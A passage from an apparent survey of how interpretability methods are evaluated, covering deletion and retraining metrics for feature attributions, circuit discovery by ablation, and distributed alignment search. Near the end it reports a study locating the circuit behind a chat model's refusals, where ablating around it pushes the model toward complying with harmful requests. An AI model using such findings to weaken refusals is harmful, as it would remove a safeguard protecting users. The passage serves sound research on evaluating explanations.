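|---|---|---|---|
| Fall after deleting the top feature | 0.1 | 0 | Leave-one-out |
| Fall after deleting the top two | 0.1 | 0.9 | Shapley |
| Sum of scores (the output fell by 1.0 in total) | 0.1 | 1.0 | Shapley |
| Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | 0 | 0.135 | Leave-one-out |
| Infidelity, removing all three at once | 0.81 | 0 | Shapley |

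The metrics disagree about which explanation is better, even though the model is fully known. Each list of scores also leaves something out. A reader of (0, 0, 0.1) would think that *a* and *b* don't matter. With (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), the reader couldn't tell that *b* is a backup for *a*, because a model that adds 0.45 for each of them has the same Shapley values.

Real inputs also contain redundant features. Zhou and Shah's example is the review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one adjective may barely change the prediction. Some researchers answer that they define importance as the effect of a removal, but they still have to specify which removal they mean.

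### Changing the removal rule

Ju and colleagues tested how much the rule matters in practice. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 data set as positive or negative, and it reached 86.4 percent accuracy. They then compared three attribution methods, each with its own way of making a word absent:

- Leave-one-out deletes the word.
- Marg replaces the word with others that BERT considers likely in that position, and averages over them.
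- HEDGE scores a stretch of text by putting padding tokens in place of all the other words and measuring how far the prediction lies from the decision boundary.

The metrics were AOPC and AUC, the area under the curve of the probability against the number of words altered. The papers that introduced Marg and HEDGE both altered 20 percent of the words but used different combinations of metric and removal rule. Ju and colleagues computed both metrics under each rule.

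| Removal rule and metric | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Deletion, AUC (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replacement, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replacement, AUC (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
| Padding, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |
| Padding, AUC (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 |

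Leave-one-out does best whenever the metric deletes words, and Marg does best whenever it replaces them. Switching between AOPC and AUC does not change the winner. HEDGE comes last under both deletion and replacement, but first under padding.

The padding result is weaker evidence than the others because Ju and colleagues customized that metric for HEDGE after seeing HEDGE lose. The metric pads the *unimportant* words, much as HEDGE does, so HEDGE's win on it is unsurprising. The experiment still shows, as they intended, that a researcher can pick a metric that makes any of the three methods look best. The deletion and replacement rules came from earlier papers, but even there, Marg's lead over leave-one-out in AOPC is only 0.013, and the whole experiment covers one model and one data set.

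For images, the removal rule is the *baseline*, the value that replaces a removed pixel. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show that the baseline can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. Take *f* = 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> with the input (1, 5). Setting *x*<sub>1</sub> to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting *x*<sub>2</sub> to zero lowers it by 5, so *x*<sub>2</sub> seems more important. But the same noise changes the output three times as much when added to *x*<sub>1</sub> as when added to *x*<sub>2</sub>, which makes *x*<sub>1</sub> seem more important. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, occlusion and integrated gradients are among the best methods under the Deletion metric with a zero baseline. If the metric adds uniform noise instead, the best methods are saliency maps and SmoothGrad, which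 averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

They also ranked more than 15 methods on a standard image classifier, ResNet50, using over 2,000 photographs. The Deletion ranking changed greatly with the baseline. The ranking under Insertion, which starts from an image made only of baseline and puts the important pixels back, changed much less. But methods got 80 percent of their Insertion score from images very unlike any in the training data. Picard and colleagues think Insertion mostly picks out the methods that get the model away from such images fastest.

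Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, raise the same worry about LIME, whose procedure closely resembles the metrics that remove features in order of importance. In Zhou and Shah's comparison, LIME had the best combined score for comprehensiveness and sufficiency among the five ordinary methods. This result is consistent with the worry, but also with LIME being the most faithful of the five.

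### Explanations optimized for the metric

If researchers believe that a deletion metric measures faithfulness, they could skip attribution methods and search directly for the explanation that scores highest. Zhou and Shah ran such a search, building a ranking one word at a time and keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. The search tries to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with both averaged over every number of words.

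The search scored 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME, 0.469 for leave-one-out and 0.006 for a random ranking. It was expected to score well because it optimizes the metric it is scored on, so Zhou and Shah checked whether it had merely exploited the formula. It did well on three of four other metrics, and it kept its lead when they shuffled the rankings slightly. But all four metrics also work by deleting words or putting them back, so they could share any flaw in the original.

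Zhou and Shah also compared the methods without using deletions. They assigned random labels to the reviews and planted words that gave the new labels away, so a model trained on the altered data could do well only by using those words. They ran six versions of this experiment and measured what share of the planted words each method ranked at the top. The optimized explanations, which had clearly beaten LIME on the deletion metric, averaged 79 percent, the same as LIME.

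The search did beat LIME, by 0.92 to 0.84, in one version where Zhou and Shah added whole sentences to the reviews of only one class. They point out that this setup matches the way comprehensiveness and sufficiency work.

They also explain why deletion metrics are open to this kind of search. A classifier doesn't have the correct labels when researchers score its accuracy. But an attribution method has the input and the model, which are all that a deletion metric uses, so it can compute its own score and improve it.

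Others have optimized for these metrics too. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes searches for explanations with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness, and scores the results on the same two measures. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), Møller, Ibragimov and Igel trained a neural network to produce attribution maps that maximize the area under the insertion curve. The network learns to rank an image's pixels so that, when only a randomly chosen number of the top ones are kept, the classifier's output resembles its output for the full image.

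Møller and colleagues report that their method, Ra-NEM, gets higher faithfulness scores than competing methods and produces explanations quickly. They openly state their premise that faithfulness in this sense is worth having. The high scores show that the training worked. Their other checks are more useful as evidence that the maps describe the model, particularly one that randomizes the model's weights to see whether the explanation changes, which Ra-NEM passes. They also report a good score for stability under small changes to the input, but Yeh and colleagues had shown that an explanation that is the same for every input gets the best possible score on that kind of measure.

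### Inputs the model has never seen

An image model might behave erratically when a researcher paints half of a photograph black, just as the film classifier might when a word is missing. To find out how much this distorts the metrics, researchers need a model whose workings they already know.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set every weight of a network by hand so that it counts the pixels of certain colors and reports which color is most common. Each image has colored patches on a plain background. Every pixel in a patch affects the output equally, so Zhang and colleagues have a correct answer to compare attributions with.

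Zhang and colleagues made two versions of the network, one that ignores unfamiliar colors and one with extra, randomly wired channels that switch on whenever an unfamiliar color appears, to imitate a trained network's erratic behavior. They ranked attribution methods by how well they matched the correct attributions, ranked them again by three standard metrics, and measured the correlation between the rankings.

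| Metric | Network that ignores unfamiliar colors | Network that reacts to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Agreement falls for every metric and disappears for Insertion. (Sensitivity-N compares the sum of the scores for a group of pixels with the effect of removing that group.) The attribution methods have the same weakness. Occlusion and integrated gradients passed Zhang and colleagues' test when the replacement color was the true background, a dark gray with the value 20 in each channel, but failed when it was pure black, a common default.

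A method and a metric that both paint pixels black can therefore share these errors, which is the risk described earlier for deletion AUC. The drop from 0.42 to 0.02 shows that the effect can be large, but the experiment doesn't show how often it occurs in trained networks or how large it usually is. Zhang and colleagues chose how their network would react to strange colors, and they acknowledge that it doesn't fully resemble a trained one. They also tested only image models.

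### Removing features and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) deals with inputs unlike the training data by training a new model on them. Its procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share with the average color, and trains a new model from scratch on the altered images. If the new model does badly, the attribution method must have found pixels that carried useful information.

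ResNet50 classified 76.68 percent of normal ImageNet photographs correctly. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90 percent of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A new model trained on images with 90 percent of their pixels missing got 63.53 percent right. Most of the original drop therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with such images rather than from lost information.

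On three large image data sets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did no better after retraining than picking pixels at random or using a simple edge detector that does not use the model. Without retraining, these basic methods had all seemed to work. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better than random even after retraining.

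ROAR removes the need to assume that the original model handles missing pixels sensibly. But it tests a new model, as Hooker and colleagues concede, and this introduces a different assumption. According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026), the assumption is that once the most important features are gone, the remaining data should hold almost no information about the right answer.

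A model doesn't have to use all the information it gets. Suppose features *a* and *b* each reveal the answer, and the original model uses only *a*. A perfect explanation names *a*, but a new model trained without *a* learns to use *b* and loses no accuracy, so the explanation looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues had noticed this problem with redundant features and hoped that removing larger and larger shares of the features would expose it.

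Cai and colleagues identify another problem with ROAR, which involves negative scores. In a photo of a kite, the bird of prey, the hooked beak may count as evidence for "kite" but even more for "eagle", so it can get a negative score for "kite". ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first and leaves the beak in place, and the new model learns to recognize kites by their beaks. In their own tests, three gradient-based methods again did worse than random under ROAR. Integrated gradients was the best of the three on one data set and the worst on another.

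Cai and colleagues repair the metric by keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and by retraining only the last layer of the original model. They also run a version that removes pixels by the absolute value of their scores, and they measure the gap in accuracy between the two versions. Integrated gradients had the largest gap on all three small data sets. They take this as a sign that the repaired metric works, because theory had led them to expect integrated gradients to perform best.

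They explain this expectation by noting that integrated gradients uses an explicit baseline to represent a missing feature. Their metric uses the same baseline to blank out pixels, so the repair has reintroduced a shared assumption, this time about what "missing" means. Even so, the metric can give a poor score to the method its designers expected to win. On SwinT, an image transformer, integrated gradients scored only 3.31, compared with 14.43 for SmoothGrad and 21.50 for integrated gradients on ResNet50.

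ROAR's scores also depend on the shape of the region removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) compared two ways of removing half the pixels from a data set of bird photographs. Removing them at scattered random points left the retrained model with 71 percent accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28 percent. By ROAR's standard the rectangle is a far better explanation of the model, even though both sets of pixels were chosen without using any information about it.

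Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from real attribution methods. The blurring didn't use the model, so it couldn't add information about the model. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had already reported something similar in 2021. Smoothing its own method's maps raised the method's ROAR result to the level of two rivals with smoother maps.

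This casts some doubt on the top scores of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared in the original study. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while other methods removed more scattered pixels. ROAR alone can't show whether the two methods found what the model uses or benefited from producing compact shapes.

### Attributions for language models

Chatbots write one token at a time, and researchers can ask which words of the prompt led to each one. Deleting words from the prompt again creates strange inputs. *Soft* metrics are meant to reduce this problem by removing words at random, with probabilities that depend on their attribution scores. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of being kept when the metric tests sufficiency, and the same chance of being removed when it tests comprehensiveness. To remove a word, the metric sets its embedding,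 the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zero.

Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that methods can score well on these metrics just by giving higher scores overall. For example, if a method gives every word 0.99, the sufficiency test keeps almost the whole prompt, so the output hardly changes. The comprehensiveness test removes almost the whole prompt, so the output changes a great deal. Both results count as successes, so the method gets nearly full marks on both tests without identifying which words matter.

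The correction raises each score to a power α, chosen so that the scores average a fixed value π. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.6. If π is 0.4, squaring them gives 0.64 and 0.16, which have the right average. Two methods with the same π keep the same expected number of words, so neither benefits from giving higher scores overall. If a method gave every word 0.99, the correction would change every score to π, which amounts to picking words at random.

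Huang and Chan tested attribution methods on Llama and Mistral models under the new metrics, including their own gradient-based method, Grad-ELLM. Grad-ELLM did well on comprehensiveness, and no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The correction removes a real flaw, and the mixed result suggests that they didn't tune the metrics to favor their own method. But both metrics still set embeddings to zero, so they assume that the model's response to a zeroed word shows how much it relied on that word. A conclusion about medical images from Akter et al. (2026), *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, also applies here. Scores of this kind depend on the replacement values, the regions and the order of removal, and are best treated as one piece of evidence among several.

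## Circuits found and tested by ablation

Researchers ablate the connections between a model's components to find which parts of the model produce its output, much as they delete words to find which parts of an input affect that output. They usually test the circuit they find with more ablations.

### Finding a circuit

The most studied example is *indirect object identification*. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers pair this prompt with a *counterfactual* one of the same form but with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Because no name appears twice, the counterfactual prompt has no right answer and gives no evidence for "Mary".

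The *logit difference* measures the behavior. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. If "Mary" gets a logit of 14 and "John" gets 10, the logit difference is 4.

Each attention head and MLP block reads what earlier ones have written, so researchers can draw the model as a graph with an edge from each component to every later one. ACDC, an automatic procedure that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works backward through this graph from the output:

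1. Run the model on both prompts and store all the activations.
2. Pick an edge from component *u* to component *v*. Give *v* the activation that *u* had on the counterfactual prompt, and leave *u*'s other connections alone.
3. If the output barely changes, leave that edge patched for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge. The edges that remain unpatched at the end are the circuit.

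This takes a separate run of the model for every edge. *Attribution patching* is a faster approximation that estimates all the effects from gradients. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, give the estimate for one edge as

effect ≈ (*a*<sub>*u*</sub> − *a*′<sub>*u*</sub>) × ∂*m*/∂*a*<sub>*v*</sub>,

where *a*<sub>*u*</sub> and *a*′<sub>*u*</sub> are the outputs of *u* on the original and counterfactual prompts, and the last term is how steeply the logit difference *m* rises with the input to *v*. If *u* outputs 6 on one prompt and −1 on the other, and the slope is 0.2, the estimated effect is 1.4. The slope at a single point can mislead, so a variant uses integrated gradients between the two prompts.

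Other methods learn a *mask*, a number for each edge that sets how strongly to ablate it. They train the mask to ablate as many edges as possible while keeping the output close to the full model's.

### Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, researchers run the model on the original prompts, ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behavior remains. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

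*f* = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)] / [*m*(full model) − *m*(empty)],

where "empty" means the model with every component ablated. If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the circuit 3.2 and the empty model 0.5, then *f* = 2.7/3.5, or about 0.77. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. The score can exceed 1 if the ablated components had been working against the right answer, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than the empty model.

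ACDC discards the edges it can patch without changing the output. The metric then ablates those edges and checks whether the output changes, so the circuit has already passed a version of the test before it is scored. Methods that learn a mask optimize an objective close to the metric.

Finding a circuit by ablation and testing it by ablation both assume that a model's response to a mixture of activations from different sources shows which components it normally relies on. Suppose two heads each supply the right name and either is enough. When ACDC patches the first, the output doesn't change, so ACDC removes that head. Patching the second then does change the output, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit has perfect faithfulness but leaves out a head that the model uses.

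### Six choices in every ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that together specify an ablation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or sparse features |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise, or the value from another prompt |
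| Token positions | All of them, or only those the hypothesis specifies |
| Direction | Remove information from an original prompt, or restore it on a counterfactual one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven published studies of model internals and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues tested how much the ablation method affects a circuit's score by rescoring the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues had replaced the nodes outside the circuit with mean values, treated each token position separately, and reported that the circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues varied the component type, the replacement value and the token positions, some combinations gave scores above 100 percent and others below 0.

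Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score, while resampling or ablating at every position tended to lower it. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so ablating those edges at those positions tests their hypothesis most closely. This test gave a median score well above 100 percent.

The score also depends on whether you average the logit differences before or after taking percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, or 100 percent. Taking percentages first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by taking percentages first. Miller and colleagues also found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched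 the model much better on average than on individual prompts.

The 87 percent figure depends on both the circuit and the procedure Wang and colleagues used, and a search guided by another procedure might have kept different edges. This does not show that they found the wrong circuit.

### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues next studied models with known algorithms. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, with no training. One such model, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For "axbx" it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

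One connection in X-Proportion runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses this connection only for the position of each character. These positions don't depend on the text, so replacing the connection's value with one resampled from another text never changes the output, and resampling leaves the connection out of the circuit. Replacing the value with zero removes the position information and changes the output, so zero ablation keeps the connection in the circuit.

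Conmy and colleagues used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer when they tested ACDC and two other algorithms, one that learns masks and one based on gradients. All three use resampling or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit instead, and adapted the other two algorithms to work on edges as ACDC does. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. The same happened with a compiled model that reverses its input.

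The algorithms had been failing the earlier test because it measured something they weren't searching for. Their perfect scores on the new test are less impressive than they sound, because it defines the correct answer as the set of edges that matter under resampling, which is what the algorithms search for.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, and that researchers should decide whether working out positions is part of what they want to explain. This is a fair defense of matching the ablations. Resampling is a good test of whether certain connections compute the proportion of x's *given* the positions, but a poor test of whether those connections are everything the model needs.

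### Matched ablations in the MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods under fixed conditions. It covers four tasks (indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four language models, from GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Faithfulness usually depends on circuit size, so MIB builds ten circuits from each method's ranking of the edges, holding between 0.1 and 100 percent of them. It then plots *f* against the share of edges *k* and computes two areas:

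CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*<sub>*k*</sub>) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*<sub>*k*</sub>)| d*k*.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards methods for finding components that help with the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards matching the full model, including any components that hurt its performance, and 0 is best. If *f* stayed at 1.4 for every circuit size, CPR would be 1.4 and CMD would be 0.4.

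All of MIB's scoring uses activations from counterfactual prompts. To find circuits, Mueller and colleagues ran attribution patching with three kinds of replacement: counterfactual activations, means, and "optimal" constants trained to harm the model's performance as little as possible. They also scored random circuits and tested each method on a small transformer trained to contain a known circuit. For that model they report AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

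These are some of their results for the indirect-object task:

| Method (replacement used in discovery) | CMD on GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD on Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching (counterfactual) | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching (counterfactual) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching (mean) | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
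| Attribution patching (optimal) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs (counterfactual) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients on activations (counterfactual) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (counterfactual) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes (no ablation) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Attribution patching had a better CMD in all eleven combinations of model and task when it used counterfactual activations, as the evaluation does, instead of means. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because discovery then resembles the evaluation more closely and partly because counterfactual activations isolate the relevant difference between prompts more precisely. CMD doesn't separate the effect of the first reason, which is a shared assumption, from that of the second, which is a real advantage.

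Counterfactual activations scored best on CPR in nine of the eleven combinations, but on the indirect-object task with Qwen-2.5 they scored 0.26, compared with 0.71 for means and 0.28 for a random circuit.

On the known circuit the order is reversed, with 0.78 for means and 0.73 for counterfactual activations. A gap of 0.05 on one model is weak evidence that means are better. But on GPT-2 the matched version had about a tenth of the mean version's CMD, and it has no comparable advantage here.

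Exact edge patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Information flow routes compare the vectors that components write and read, without intervening on the model. They had a far worse CMD than integrated gradients on inputs, but the two methods tied on the known circuit. Across the ten methods that Mueller and colleagues tested both ways, the correlation between a method's ranking on CMD for GPT-2 and its ranking on AUROC, both from best to worst, is about zero. It rises to roughly 0.35 when excluding exact patching, which they ran on fewer examples because it is slow.

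This comparison is seriously limited because the CMD scores come from ordinary language models and the AUROC comes from a specially trained one with a known circuit, so a method might work better on one kind of model. Computing CMD on the specially trained model would help settle this, but Mueller and colleagues don't report it.

### Circuits planted with interventions

The known circuit in MIB comes from a training procedure introduced in *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 86 small transformers with planted circuits. Compiled models such as X-Proportion have mostly zero weights, unlike trained models. Gupta and colleagues instead trained transformers to carry out known algorithms. Of these transformers, 85 use algorithms from compiled programs and one identifies indirect objects.

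They started from *interchange intervention training*. A researcher assigns each step of the algorithm to a component of the network, such as an attention head. During training, the procedure replaces a step's value in the algorithm with its value on a second input, and does the same to the matching component in the network. It penalizes the network whenever its output differs from the algorithm's.

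The procedure never patches components that have no assigned step, so they may end up doing part of the computation. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues patched those components too and penalized any change in the output. They trained each of their 16 main models until it passed both tests every time on validation data.

The planted circuits are therefore correct in the sense that patching gives the right results. Gupta and colleagues also checked them with other ablations. With mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation, components outside it did too. They acknowledge that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but say that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

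The position information in X-Proportion suggests how both could be right. The training penalty lets a component outside the circuit add the same constant to every output, and zero ablation is the only one of the three ablations that removes that constant.

The way researchers plant a circuit can affect how methods rank, but the direction is hard to predict. Gupta and colleagues planted circuits by patching, which could favor methods that patch, and in their tests ACDC did beat a mask-learning method and plain attribution patching. But they noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, which may have held back the methods that rely on gradients. In MIB's model, which Mueller and colleagues trained in much the same way, exact patching did worst of all.

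### Distributed alignment search

Circuit methods pick out components, whereas *distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a single variable, which may be spread over many neurons. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the original sum is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the first sum's carry of 1 is replaced with the second sum's carry of 0, the hypothesized algorithm gives 32 instead of 42.

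DAS tries to make the same change inside the model. It rotates a layer's activation into new coordinates, replaces a few of them with their values on the counterfactual sum, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the model. If the model now answers 32, the replacement counts as a success. The proportion of successes is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

DAS adjusts the rotation to maximize successes while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers then score the result by its accuracy on new pairs of prompts, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. The metric is thus the method's own objective, computed on held-out data.

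DAS had the best average across layers in 19 of MIB's 20 comparisons. On Gemma-2, it reached 77 percent for the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, compared with 63 percent for a method that selects individual coordinates without rotating them. Mueller and colleagues were not surprised, since only DAS learns its features from the hypothesized algorithm, and they reasonably treat its score as a ceiling for methods that don't.

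The lead is less clear when each method is compared at its best layer. For the answer itself, swapping the whole activation, which requires no search for features, succeeded every time on Gemma-2, while DAS succeeded 97 percent of the time.

But DAS's average accuracy for the carry was 31 percent on Gemma-2, no better than chance, and 54 percent on Llama 3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a way that a rotation can't isolate. Because DAS can get a low score when the hypothesis is wrong, a high score is some evidence for the hypothesis.

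MIB also has a private test set. For the indirect-object task, it contains names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data. Most circuit methods got nearly the same CMD on it as on the public test. Integrated gradients on inputs, for example, scored 0.03 on GPT-2 on both tests. This is good evidence that the methods hadn't memorized particular names or been tuned to the public test. But the private test uses the same kinds of swaps as the public one, so it provides little evidence about whether a swap reveals how the model normally works.

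### Mappings that fit any network

DAS can fail partly because it is limited to rotating the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction and allowed any reversible mapping from activations to new coordinates, however complicated.

They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, such a mapping can perfectly match any network to any algorithm. One condition is that different inputs produce different activations. Each activation then identifies its input, so a powerful enough mapping can compute the algorithm's variables itself, even if the network never does. It can also translate a swapped variable back into an activation that produces the required output.

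Their experiments reached the same result. With flexible mappings, language models with random weights scored 100 percent on the indirect-object task. These untrained networks serve as a *null baseline*, a test with the supposed source of success removed. If untrained networks always pass, a trained network's pass is not evidence that it learned the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also found good mappings for the smallest Pythia language models, which can't do the task.

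The proof doesn't apply to ordinary DAS, because rotations are too limited to fit everything. But it shows how much the interpretation of a DAS score depends on the assumption that models store variables along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models store some information in other ways. Researchers could miss that information if they allow only rotations, but could find variables that aren't there if they allow any mapping. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score, so a mapping's complexity may carry information that its accuracy doesn't. They know of no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy.

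This matters for MIB, which accepts any reversible mapping from its users. Mueller and colleagues hope that more complex mappings will do better on the carry variable. If one does, it may have found a carry variable that rotations missed, or it may be computing the carry itself. Training the same kind of mapping on an untrained copy of the model would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Several checks instead of one score

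Some recent work uses different replacement values for discovery and scoring. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits of individual neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They ranked neurons in Llama 3.1 by attribution against a counterfactual sentence, then scored the circuits with mean ablation on 40 held-out pairs per task.

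They also report *completeness*, which uses the same ratio as faithfulness but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. The best value is 0. Completeness can detect when a circuit contains only one of the two interchangeable heads, because the other still performs the task after the circuit is ablated. With about 200 neurons, Arora and colleagues got nearly perfect scores on both measures. But Mueller and colleagues point out that removing part of a circuit may be enough to ruin performance, so a good completeness score doesn't show that the circuit contains everything relevant.

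A circuit may not be unique even if it scores high on a strict test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC on five Pythia models to extract 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges, but each worked on the other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on equally common tokens also gave different circuits.

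The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt, to check that their tests could detect a real difference. Ablations had already shown that the two rules used different components in six of these models, and the tests detected the difference.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that many studies score a larger circuit than the one they discovered. If the method selects one edge leaving a head, the evaluation keeps every edge leaving that head. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

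Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library that reports six checks instead of a single score:

- recovery of the behavior when counterfactual activations replace everything outside the circuit
- recovery when zeros or means replace it
- stability when discovery uses different samples of the data
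- robustness to changes in the prompts, such as paraphrases
- comparison with random circuits of the same size
- transfer to a related task

The first two checks can disagree sharply. These are the results for four methods on GPT-2's indirect-object task:

| Discovery method | Recovery with counterfactual activations | Recovery with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.70 |
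| Attribution patching with an adaptive path | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The three versions of attribution patching use counterfactual activations to find circuits. All three score perfectly when the ablation test also uses counterfactual activations, so their scores differ only under zero ablation. Contextual decomposition tracks how much each component contributes during an ordinary run and needs no counterfactual prompt. It scores slightly lower than attribution patching on the counterfactual test and highest under zero ablation.

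The pattern is consistent with a shared assumption, but it comes from one run per method, and ACDC is an exception. ACDC also patches with counterfactual activations, yet it scored only 0.21 and 0.04. Seth and colleagues attribute these low scores to their own protocol, which forced ACDC's circuit to have a fixed number of components. A low score under zero ablation is also ambiguous, because zero ablation removes constants that the circuit may not have been meant to explain.

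Seth and colleagues also compared the circuits with a published list of 15 attention heads for this task. Attribution patching found 60 percent of them. The top 15 components from contextual decomposition included none of the listed heads, since 12 of the components were MLP blocks, which the list leaves out.

Comparison with random circuits puts high scores in perspective. On Gemma-2, a circuit with perfect recovery under counterfactual patching did only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size. On a small Llama model, the circuit kept 371 of the 528 components, so a good score there is less impressive than it sounds.

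In an example directly related to safety, they looked for the circuit that makes a small Qwen chat model refuse harmful requests. When they replaced the activations outside the circuit with counterfactual ones, the circuit recovered 85 percent of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests. When they replaced those activations with zeros, the model leaned further toward complying with harmful requests than the full model does with harmless ones. An engineer who saw only the 85 percent figure might conclude that keeping this circuit intact would preserve the refusals.

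Most of CircuitKIT's checks still replace activations and watch the output, so adding more checks doesn't always test more assumptions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses the same kind of test to look for inputs that a DAS result explains badly. It links two inputs if swapping the variable between them works in both directions, then groups inputs that are mostly linked to each other. This can reveal a group of inputs on which the explanation fails despite a respectable average, but it can't show whether successful swaps reflect the model's normal computation, because it uses the same swaps to group the inputs.

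Seth and colleagues also tested using the scores to shrink a model. They removed 30 percent of a Llama model's components, choosing them by ten methods, and measured how accurately it still answered yes-or-no questions. Methods with higher faithfulness under counterfactual patching tended to leave the model less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.78). This was one model and one task, and in their wider tests the direction of the relationship changed from task to task.

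## Dictionary features scored by reconstruction loss

A circuit is only as easy to understand as its parts. Researchers train sparse autoencoders in the hope of finding clearer parts than single neurons. They start from an assumption about what activations are made of. If a layer outputs a list of *n* numbers, *x*, the assumption is that

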